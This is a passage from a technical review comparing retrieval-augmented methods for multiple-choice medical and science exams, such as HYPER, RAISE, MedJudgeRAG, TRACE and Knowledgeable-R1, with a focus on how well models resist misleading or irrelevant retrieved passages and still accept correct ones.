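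HYPER needs two extra model calls and two extra searches per question. In a timing run on all 1,273 MedQA questions, Qwen3-4B took 529 seconds with HYPER, 356 with single-query retrieval and 100 with no retrieval. Developers could use the extra computation for reasoning instead. The version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length scored 86.7% on MedQA with no passages, slightly more than the standard version with HYPER (85.8%).

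### When the provisional answer is wrong

A worry about this design is that when the provisional answer is wrong, searching for evidence in its favour will retrieve misleading passages. Chang and colleagues split their results by whether the provisional answer was right, which lets us test this.

| Method | Guess right (6,888) | Guess wrong or unreadable (2,560) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 88.9% | 35.7% |
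| Question as the query | 85.5% | 39.3% |
| LC-MQR (three paraphrases) | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| HYPER | 91.9% | 39.8% |
| HYPER without the support query | 89.4% | 37.9% |
| HYPER without the distinction query | 91.2% | 36.6% |
| HYPER without the feature query | 90.7% | 38.3% |

HYPER did better than plain paraphrasing by 5.7 points (about 390 questions) when the guess was right, but worse by 2.1 points (about 54 questions) when it was wrong. About 97% of HYPER's extra correct answers over single-query retrieval came from questions on which the guess was already right. HYPER therefore works mostly by preventing right guesses from turning into wrong answers, and it still corrected about as many wrong guesses as single-query retrieval did.

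The final answer repeated the wrong guess in 41.3% of cases. This does not show that the search reinforced the error, because a model often makes the same mistake twice without any passages. The models got 64.3% of these questions wrong in the closed-book runs, but Chang and colleagues do not report how often the answers in those runs repeated the wrong guess.

In the ablations, dropping the support query's passages left the repeat rate at 41.3% and made the model abandon more of its right guesses (10.6% instead of 8.1%). Dropping the distinction query's passages raised the repeat rate to 44.4%. So the support passages do not seem to make the model keep wrong guesses, and the passages that compare options do help it drop them. Only on MedQA was the repeat rate slightly higher with the support query (43.8%) than without it (42.6%).

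However, these ablations remove only one query's passages, and the model still wrote the other two queries from notes that contained the wrong guess. In one MedQA question, for example, a man develops kidney failure and mottled purplish feet two weeks after a heart catheterisation, and his blood contains many eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The gold answer is cholesterol embolisation, in which cholesterol from an artery wall lodges in smaller vessels. The biopsy shows spindle-shaped gaps left by cholesterol crystals, but Qwen3-4B took them as a sign of eosinophil-related inflammation of the blood vessels.

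All three queries contained that misreading. The distinction query named cholesterol embolisation, but it compared the options on eosinophils and biopsy findings, and the search returned textbook passages on inflamed vessels. The model then rejected cholesterol embolisation, which was the gold answer. Naming the gold answer in a query therefore does not guarantee that the search will find evidence for it.

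Results also varied between reader models. After wrong guesses on MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.8 points lower with HYPER than with single-query retrieval, while the other three models scored 0.2 to 5.2 points higher.

The final prompt may also reveal the provisional answer without stating it, because fifteen passages chosen around one option hint at that option. When Qwen3-30B planned the search and Qwen3-4B answered, MedQA accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.9%. The better planner probably found better evidence, but it also guessed right more often, and its choice of passages could have revealed those guesses to the smaller model.

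### Training a retriever on the options

Another approach changes how the retriever represents the query. In *Options-Aware Dense Retrieval for Multiple-Choice query Answering*, Singh and Shrivastava (2025) observe that a search works best when the query contains both the question and the correct answer. Because the correct answer is unknown at test time, they trained a retriever to imitate such a query.

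Each training example has three texts: the question with the correct answer, the question with all four options, and the question with only the three wrong ones. Let their vectors be $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{n}$. Training lowers a triplet loss, which in its usual form is

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \lVert \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{p} \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{n} \rVert + \mu\right)$$

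where $\mu$ is a fixed margin. This pulls the query with all the options towards the query with the correct answer, and pushes the one with only wrong options away.

The retriever was tested on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens, where it picks sentences from the text each question is about. Before training, searching with the question alone found 53.6% of the sentences that searching with the question and correct answer found. Adding all the options to the search lowered this to 50.3%, and training the retriever raised it to 62.1%. When DeBERTaV3-base, a small model, answered from the retrieved sentences, its accuracy was 44.6% with the question-only search and 51.6% with the trained retriever. On the harder questions, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 43.2%.

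The query includes every option, but to place a new question near its correct answer, the retriever has to give some options more weight than others. In effect, the query vector encodes a guess at the answer. Avigad and colleagues found the same tendency in retrievers not trained for it. When the guess is a distractor, the search should favour sentences about that distractor, and no later step would detect this. The questions in QuALITY cannot measure how often this happens in a collection that lacks some answers, because the text given to the model normally contains the answer.

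### A separate search for each answer

Searching once per candidate removes that bias from the query. In *Retrieving Support to Rank Answers in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Zhang, Moschitti and Vu (2025) train a retriever on triples of a question, a candidate answer and a passage that justifies the answer. For every candidate, the system searches with the question and that candidate, and a second model picks the best supporting passage. A third model then ranks the candidates together with their supporting passages. The candidates are sentences from documents, not exam options.

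On a test set called FocusQA, the ranker chose a correct sentence 28.7% of the time with no supporting passages. Adding passages from DPR, a standard retriever, lowered this to 22.2%, even though the query contained both the question and the candidate. Passages from the trained retriever raised it to 33.1%. The trained retriever returned a relevant passage in its top 200 results for 71.6% of queries, compared with 12.0% for DPR.

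FocusQA also includes background paragraphs. A paragraph of context for the question raised accuracy to 41.9%, while one for the answer lowered it to 17.2%. Text about a candidate is therefore poor evidence for it unless the text also connects the candidate to the question. In the anaemia example, a general description of beta-thalassaemia would be poor evidence for that option.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their passages help a large language model, and they acknowledge that supporting text may help no more than related text.

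### Searching step by step

RAISE, the method of Oh and colleagues, searches for the principles needed to work out an answer. A model reads the question and options and splits the problem into subquestions, each with a draft query. For each subquestion, it then writes two or three sentences of the explanation it expects to find, which replace the draft query. The retriever returns up to ten Wikipedia passages with a similarity to the query of at least 0.84. The model answers the subquestions in order, using its earlier answers, and then chooses an option.

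One subquestion was about the concentration of hydroxide ions in 0.3 M barium hydroxide. An ordinary search returned a passage on normality, a different measure of concentration. RAISE retrieved a passage that gives the compound's formula, Ba(OH)₂, which shows that each unit releases two hydroxide ions.

The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Step-Back has the model state a general principle for each subquestion before solving it.

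| Method | Mistral Small 3.1 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, no subquestions | 42.4% | 40.9% | 22.2% |
| Subquestions, no retrieval | 44.9% | 45.5% | 26.3% |
| Step-Back, no retrieval | 44.4% | 42.4% | 28.3% |
| Subquestions as queries | 46.0% | 42.9% | 24.2% |
| HyDE for each subquestion | 46.5% | 38.9% | 25.8% |
| RAISE | 51.0% | 48.0% | 30.3% |

RAISE scored highest with all three models, but its lead over the best alternative was only nine, five and four questions out of 198. For GPT-4o mini and Llama, that alternative used no retrieval, so much of RAISE's gain over a direct answer may come from splitting the problem into subquestions. Both models did worse when the subquestions were also used as queries to retrieve passages. Oh and colleagues describe the similarity cut-off as part of RAISE only, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain came from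 better queries and how much from discarding weak matches.

### When the collection covers only a wrong option

A better query doesn't help if the relevant text is missing from the collection being searched. Suppose the textbooks contained the passage on beta-thalassaemia and severe anaemia in childhood, but nothing on alpha-thalassaemia. A search for alpha-thalassaemia would probably still return passages, because most retrievers return a fixed number however poor the match. The answer each method gives would then depend on how it treats an option with no evidence.

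*MedJudgeRAG* (Seo, Cho and Kim, 2026) trains a model to label each option as supported, contradicted or having insufficient evidence. If an option is supported, the model chooses it. If none is supported but some are contradicted, the model eliminates those and uses its own knowledge to choose among the rest. If the evidence is insufficient for every option, the model answers from its own knowledge alone. Seo and colleagues report that this method was more accurate than both ordinary retrieval and no retrieval on two medical exams.

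The rule is risky here, however, because if the model accepts the childhood passage as support for beta-thalassaemia, it won't use its own knowledge of alpha-thalassaemia to decide. The training data does not correct for this. Seo and colleagues kept only the GPT-5.1-written examples that reached the gold answer, so the model is never trained on a case in which following the evidence led to an error.

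Checking all the options against the same list of requirements is safer, because it distinguishes missing evidence from contrary evidence. In one variant of their method, Hsia and colleagues gave a candidate +1 for each requirement it satisfied, 0 for each one the passages did not mention, and −1 for each one it violated. If the requirements were "causes severe anaemia" and "present at birth", the childhood passage alone would give beta-thalassaemia 1 and alpha-thalassaemia 0, so the wrong option would win. Adding the passage on age of onset would show that beta-thalassaemia violates the second requirement, which would lower its score to 0 and produce a tie. In the full method, the model can also use its own knowledge in the final comparison, so it could still choose alpha-thalassaemia.

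| Method | Does every option have an equal chance of support? | Likely result if only a distractor is covered |
|---|---|---|
| HYPER | No. The guess has its own query, and other options appear only if the plan names them | A wrong guess meets little contrary evidence, and a right guess may bring back text about the distractor |
| Option-aware retriever | No. All the options are in the query, but training favours the likeliest | The selected text is mostly about the distractor |
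| Separate search for each answer | Yes in the search, but not in what the collection contains | The distractor has the best support, and the ranker must notice that it does not fit the question |
| RAISE | It searches for principles and not for options | The cut-off can leave a step with no passages, and the model may then use its own knowledge |
| A verdict for each option | Yes in the judging, but one search serves all the options | The model chooses the distractor if it accepts the passage as support |
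| Shared requirements | Yes in the checking, but one search serves all the options | The gold answer's requirements are "not stated", and it can still win the comparison |

The last column is based on how the methods work, not on experiments. A direct test would take questions the model had answered correctly without retrieved passages, delete every passage that supports the correct answer, keep those about one wrong option, and count how often each method chose that option.

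## Instructing and training models to resist misleading passages

A model given a misleading passage can still answer correctly if it relies more on what it learned in training or detects that the passage doesn't apply. Developers encourage this with instructions in the prompt or with further training. Like filters, both methods may also keep the model from using passages that would correct its mistakes.

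### An instruction to use only applicable passages

MisleadQA pairs each question with matched true and false passages. Wang and colleagues repeated this test with a stricter prompt, which required the model to answer only from evidence about the exact case in the question, not to correct that evidence from its own knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the applicable evidence was missing or contradictory. The original prompt included no guidance on using the passages.

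The table shows averages for the six models. The rows for the gold passage alone cover all 959 questions, and the other rows cover only questions the models had answered correctly closed-book.

| Passages | Prompt | Gold answer | Lure | Abstention | Another wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | Original | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| | Strict | 7.0% | 15.1% | 77.9% | 0.1% |
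| False only | Original | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| | Strict | 13.9% | 69.4% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Gold only | Original | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| | Strict | 91.3% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Gold and out-of-scope | Original | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| | Strict | 93.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Gold and false | Original | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| | Strict | 42.3% | 12.6% | 44.5% | 0.7% |

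When the only passage was true but about another case, the strict prompt halved the lure rate. It also lowered the share of correct answers by 50 points, a loss of about 3.5 correct answers for every lure avoided. The models were mostly following the rules, which require them to abstain when no passage applies. Measuring only the lure rate would miss this loss.

Wang and colleagues tested the strict prompt only with an "Insufficient information" option, which most exams lack. The models abstained in 77.9% of answers, and it is unknown what they would have chosen without that option. Their accuracy would have been 84.8% if all those answers had gone to the gold answer, and the lure rate would have been 92.9% if all had gone to the lure.

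A developer could instead return the model's closed-book answer whenever the model abstains. Wang and colleagues selected only questions that the model answers correctly closed-book, so this fallback would score 84.8% with the strict prompt and 69.0% with the original one. On questions the model gets wrong closed-book, the fallback would return that wrong answer.

The averages also include an outlier, OLMo-2-13B, which still chose the lure in 62.6% of cases with the out-of-scope passage alone. For the other five models, the average lure rate fell from 20.6% to 5.5%.

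The 7.4-point fall in accuracy with the gold passage alone is harder to explain, since the rules call for the gold answer there. Abstentions rose by less than a point and most of the lost answers went to wrong options, so extra caution was not the main reason. Qwen3-8B scored 77.9% and Qwen3-14B 81.3%, while the other four models scored between 93.0% and 99.4%. The longer prompt may have disrupted those two models' choice of letter. Wang and colleagues changed several rules at once, so it is unclear from their test which one lowered accuracy.

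The strict prompt barely reduced the lure rate for false passages, which is consistent with its rules. Under those rules, a false passage about the right case is applicable evidence and the model is forbidden from correcting it, so a model that follows the rules will choose the lure.

Asking for scepticism avoids that contradiction but is also not enough. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a prompt that told models to put the correct answer first and to be suspicious of passages that might be misleading. Qwen2.5-14B's score on NQ-Swap, a set of general-knowledge questions, still fell from 91.5% closed-book to 42.0% with misleading passages.

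### Missing evidence and false evidence

Instructing a model to abstain works much better when the evidence is missing than when it is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared the two conditions using three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from two general-knowledge sets and required short written answers rather than a choice between options.

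For 532 questions, Setiawan took a passage containing the right answer and replaced that answer with a plausible wrong one, such as another person's name. The prompt included the altered passage and four others that did not contain the answer. In a second condition, all five passages lacked the answer. Only abstaining counted as correct in both conditions.

When told to abstain if the passages contained too little information, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing, but an average of 41.6% when the altered passage was present. The instruction covers only cases where there is too little information to answer, and the altered passage supplies enough. Having the models reason step by step about whether they had enough information before deciding lowered the rate only to 37.8%.

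Setiawan tested five methods, one of which had no instruction to abstain. Across the five, the models gave 2,350 answers to questions with an altered passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 4.3% were correct, and 36.2% were other wrong answers. With the explicit instruction to abstain, 63% of answers repeated the planted one and 3% were correct.

The 4.3% is a poor measure of whether models abandon what they know. Without passages, they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they had little knowledge to abandon. Every method also required the models to answer from the passages alone, so a model that answered correctly from memory broke its instructions.

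Together with MisleadQA, these results suggest that instructing a model to abstain helps mainly with faults it can detect in the text. A wrong date or place is detectable only if the passage states it, and nothing in the text shows that a value given for the right case is false.

Even when all five passages supported the right answer, the instruction reduced the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the answers they withheld had been correct.

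### Fine-tuning on distracting passages

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the passages don't help, which suits exams better than abstaining does.

The training set had 800 general-knowledge questions, each with five passages and the right answer. In the "hard" version, half of the examples combined one relevant passage with four that scored highly on the paper's measure of distracting effect. The other half had five distracting passages and no relevant one, so the model had to learn to answer correctly despite them. Two comparison sets used the top five passages from an ordinary search, one with reranking and one without.

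The table gives accuracy on short-answer questions, averaged over four test sets with equal weight.

| Training passages | 3B, relevant passage present | 3B, none relevant | 8B, relevant passage present | 8B, none relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.2% | 20.8% | 64.6% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary search | 63.6% | 19.9% | 70.7% | 30.7% |
| Reranked search | 61.9% | 18.7% | 71.4% | 31.7% |
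| Hard | 65.1% | 31.4% | 69.4% | 39.8% |

Most of the benefit came on questions with no relevant passage, where a model can succeed only by using its own knowledge. On these questions, hard training raised the 3B model's accuracy by more than 10 points, while training on ordinary search results slightly lowered it.

Amiraz and colleagues summarise the gain as "up to a 7.5% increase", meaning percentage points. The largest overall gain over the comparison sets was on WebQA, where the 3B model's score rose from 42.1% to 49.7%, a relative increase of 18%.

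A third of the test cases used passages collected the same way as the hard training set, which could favour the models trained on it. However, Amiraz and colleagues also looked at the cases from ordinary and reranked searches separately, and found large gains in those without a relevant passage.

### A reward for finding useful text

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on example answers. The model writes several responses to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a response can get the top score even if it relied on an irrelevant document and reached the right answer by luck.

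Lee and colleagues added a second reward to address this. Their training questions came with distracting text, a helpful hint, both or neither. The model had to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge model compared that part with the reference text:

$$r_{\text{evidence}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the extracted information matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

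They called this the Rationale-Aware Reward and combined it with the reward for the final answer. The table shows its effect on GPQA Diamond as pass@k percentages. "Prompting" means a prompt designed to find information in large collections, and "supervised" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same training set.

| Model | Added text | No remedy | Prompting | Supervised | Answer reward | Both rewards |
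|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 22.5 | 25.4 | 10.8 | 31.1 | 32.5 |
| | Unrelated chat | 24.3 | 26.4 | 18.3 | 33.7 | 34.6 |
| | Similar documents | 20.8 | 27.1 | 14.5 | 29.5 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 17.4 | 19.4 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| | Unrelated chat | 17.3 | 18.3 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 23.3 |
| | Similar documents | 27.4 | 25.9 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 38.1 |
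| Qwen3-30B | Random documents | 42.3 | 40.2 | 28.5 | 45.1 | 45.5 |
| | Unrelated chat | 53.4 | 54.4 | 27.6 | 56.2 | 57.7 |
| | Similar documents | 50.9 | 51.3 | 29.9 | 50.2 | 53.3 |

Combining the two rewards gave the highest score in all nine rows. It beat the answer reward alone by an average of 2.0 points, or about four questions, and by more than about three points in only one row. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores of both Qwen models, in one case by 26 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing abilities.

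Only part of the improvement comes from resisting misleading passages. Before training, the DeepSeek model scored 30.0% with no added text. After training with both rewards, it scored 39.1% with random documents, so it had also become better at the exam in general, or at finishing its answers in a readable form.

The untrained scores for the Qwen models are also puzzling. In Lee and colleagues' main test, the two models scored 60.7% and 60.3% with similar documents. Those scores are well above the 20.8% and 50.9% listed here, and above any score the trained models achieved with that kind of text. The model versions or settings must have differed, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.

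The prompts in the GPQA test contained no useful passage, so the test doesn't measure the skill that the second reward trains most directly. None of the added documents were written to support a wrong option either, so it is still unknown whether this training would lower the lure rate.

### Comparing the question with a close neighbour

*RaCoT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out the detail that separates the question from a similar one, without training the reader. A stronger model writes a contrasting question that resembles the original but has a different answer, and adds a note on the difference. For the anaemia question, a suitable contrast would be one about severe anaemia that first appears in childhood, with a note that the age of onset decides the answer.

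The method writes a new search query from the two questions and the note, drops passages that seem irrelevant in light of the note, and includes the note in the final prompt. The last step could help a reader reject the passage on beta-thalassaemia by drawing attention to the words "at birth".

With Qwen2.5-7B, RaCoT scored 72.1% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 71.4% for the best competing retrieval method and 65.2% for the model's chat version with ordinary retrieval. With Llama 3 8B, the corresponding scores were 71.2%, 70.3% and 58.6%. RaCoT's lead over the best competing method was less than one percentage point with both models. These scores don't separate the effect of the note on the reader from the effects of the new query and the filter.

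The test itself is also open to doubt. GPT-4o scored only 53.2% with retrieval, far below much smaller models, which suggests a problem with the format or scoring. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues added misleading passages to questions from ARC-Challenge and a second set, and accuracy fell by 8.6% for RaCoT and by at least 15% for its competitors. They say they sampled 5,000 questions from each set, but ARC-Challenge has only 2,590.

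### Resistance and openness to correction

A model that ignored every passage would never be misled by one, but it would also gain nothing from retrieval. A fair test therefore needs two measures. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of conflicting biomedical evidence, measures how often a model that was wrong without a passage stays wrong after reading a correct one, and how often a model that was right without a passage becomes wrong after reading an incorrect one. A model that ignored every passage would get the worst possible score on the first measure and a perfect score on the second.

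In one method Setiawan tested, the model answers each question with and without passages, and the system abstains if the closed-book answer is reasonably confident and differs from the answer given with passages. With this method, the rate of answering from altered passages fell from 41.6% to 13.3%. But the system also abstained on 49.8% of the questions that the model had answered correctly with good passages.

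Training can strike a better balance. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a form of reinforcement learning that favours the model's own knowledge. The model writes some answers with passages and some without. Training then treats the closed-book answers as if the model had given them with the passages in the prompt, and compares both groups in one pool. An answer with reward $R$ gets the score

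$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the pool. If the passages mislead, the closed-book answers tend to have positive scores, and training makes them more likely even when the passages are present. If the passages help, the closed-book answers tend to have negative scores, which the method shrinks by a factor between 0.01 and 1. This keeps the model from losing the habit of falling back on its own knowledge, but it also protects some wrong answers that it should give up.

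Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, compared this method with their own, TRACE, using both correct and wrong passages. To build TRACE's training data, the model being trained proposes answers, a stronger model criticises them, and a third decides when to stop. Training then raises the probability of the correct answer $y^+$ and lowers that of a wrong answer $y^-$ from the debate. In simplified form, it minimises

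$$L = -\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \lambda \log\bigl(1 - p(y^- \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the question with its passages and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. The examples include cases where only the passages are right, where only the model is right, and where both are, so the model can't succeed by always trusting the same source.

The table gives the share of written answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over three kinds of general-knowledge question.

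| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, correct passages | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong passages | Llama 3.1 8B, correct passages | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 68.8% | 10.9% | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.8% | 22.6% | 75.3% | 38.0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 24.2% | 80.1% | 38.8% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.0% | 47.0% |
| TRACE | 89.6% | 41.4% | 89.3% | 46.2% |

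Knowledgeable-R1 scored 12.7 and 8.2 points higher than standard reinforcement learning with wrong passages, and only 1.2 and 2.1 points lower with correct ones. It still used correct passages better than the untrained models did.

TRACE did better than standard reinforcement learning on both measures, but some of its lead comes from giving more complete answers. Exact matching gives no credit for "First" when the reference is "First Lady of the United States", and TRACE includes extra training against such fragments. Without this extra training, Qwen averaged 85.0% with correct passages and 37.8% with wrong ones. The second figure is barely above Knowledgeable-R1's. Fragments would not arise on a multiple-choice exam, where the model only chooses a letter.

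For multiple-choice questions, MisleadQA measures both how well models resist misleading passages and how well they accept correct ones, but it tests only an instruction, not training. The models answered 47.9% of its questions correctly closed-book, so for more than half of the questions in the gold-passage test, they had to accept a correction or a new fact to answer correctly. The strict prompt made them worse at this. Lee and colleagues' GPQA results cover only distracting text, and Cai and colleagues report overall accuracy on ARC-Challenge, so neither study shows how often a good passage still corrects a wrong answer.

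Training a model to resist misleading passages can make it use relevant ones less well, so its value depends on how often the search finds nothing relevant. Compared with training on reranked passages, Amiraz and colleagues' hard training raised the 8B model's accuracy by 8.2 points when no passage was relevant and lowered it by 1.9 points when one was. With those effects, hard training improves overall accuracy if more than about 19% of searches find nothing relevant. In Chang and colleagues' test on MedQA, 70% of the passage sets from single-query retrieval were not useful. If the gain and loss were the same on that exam, hard training would improve overall accuracy there.
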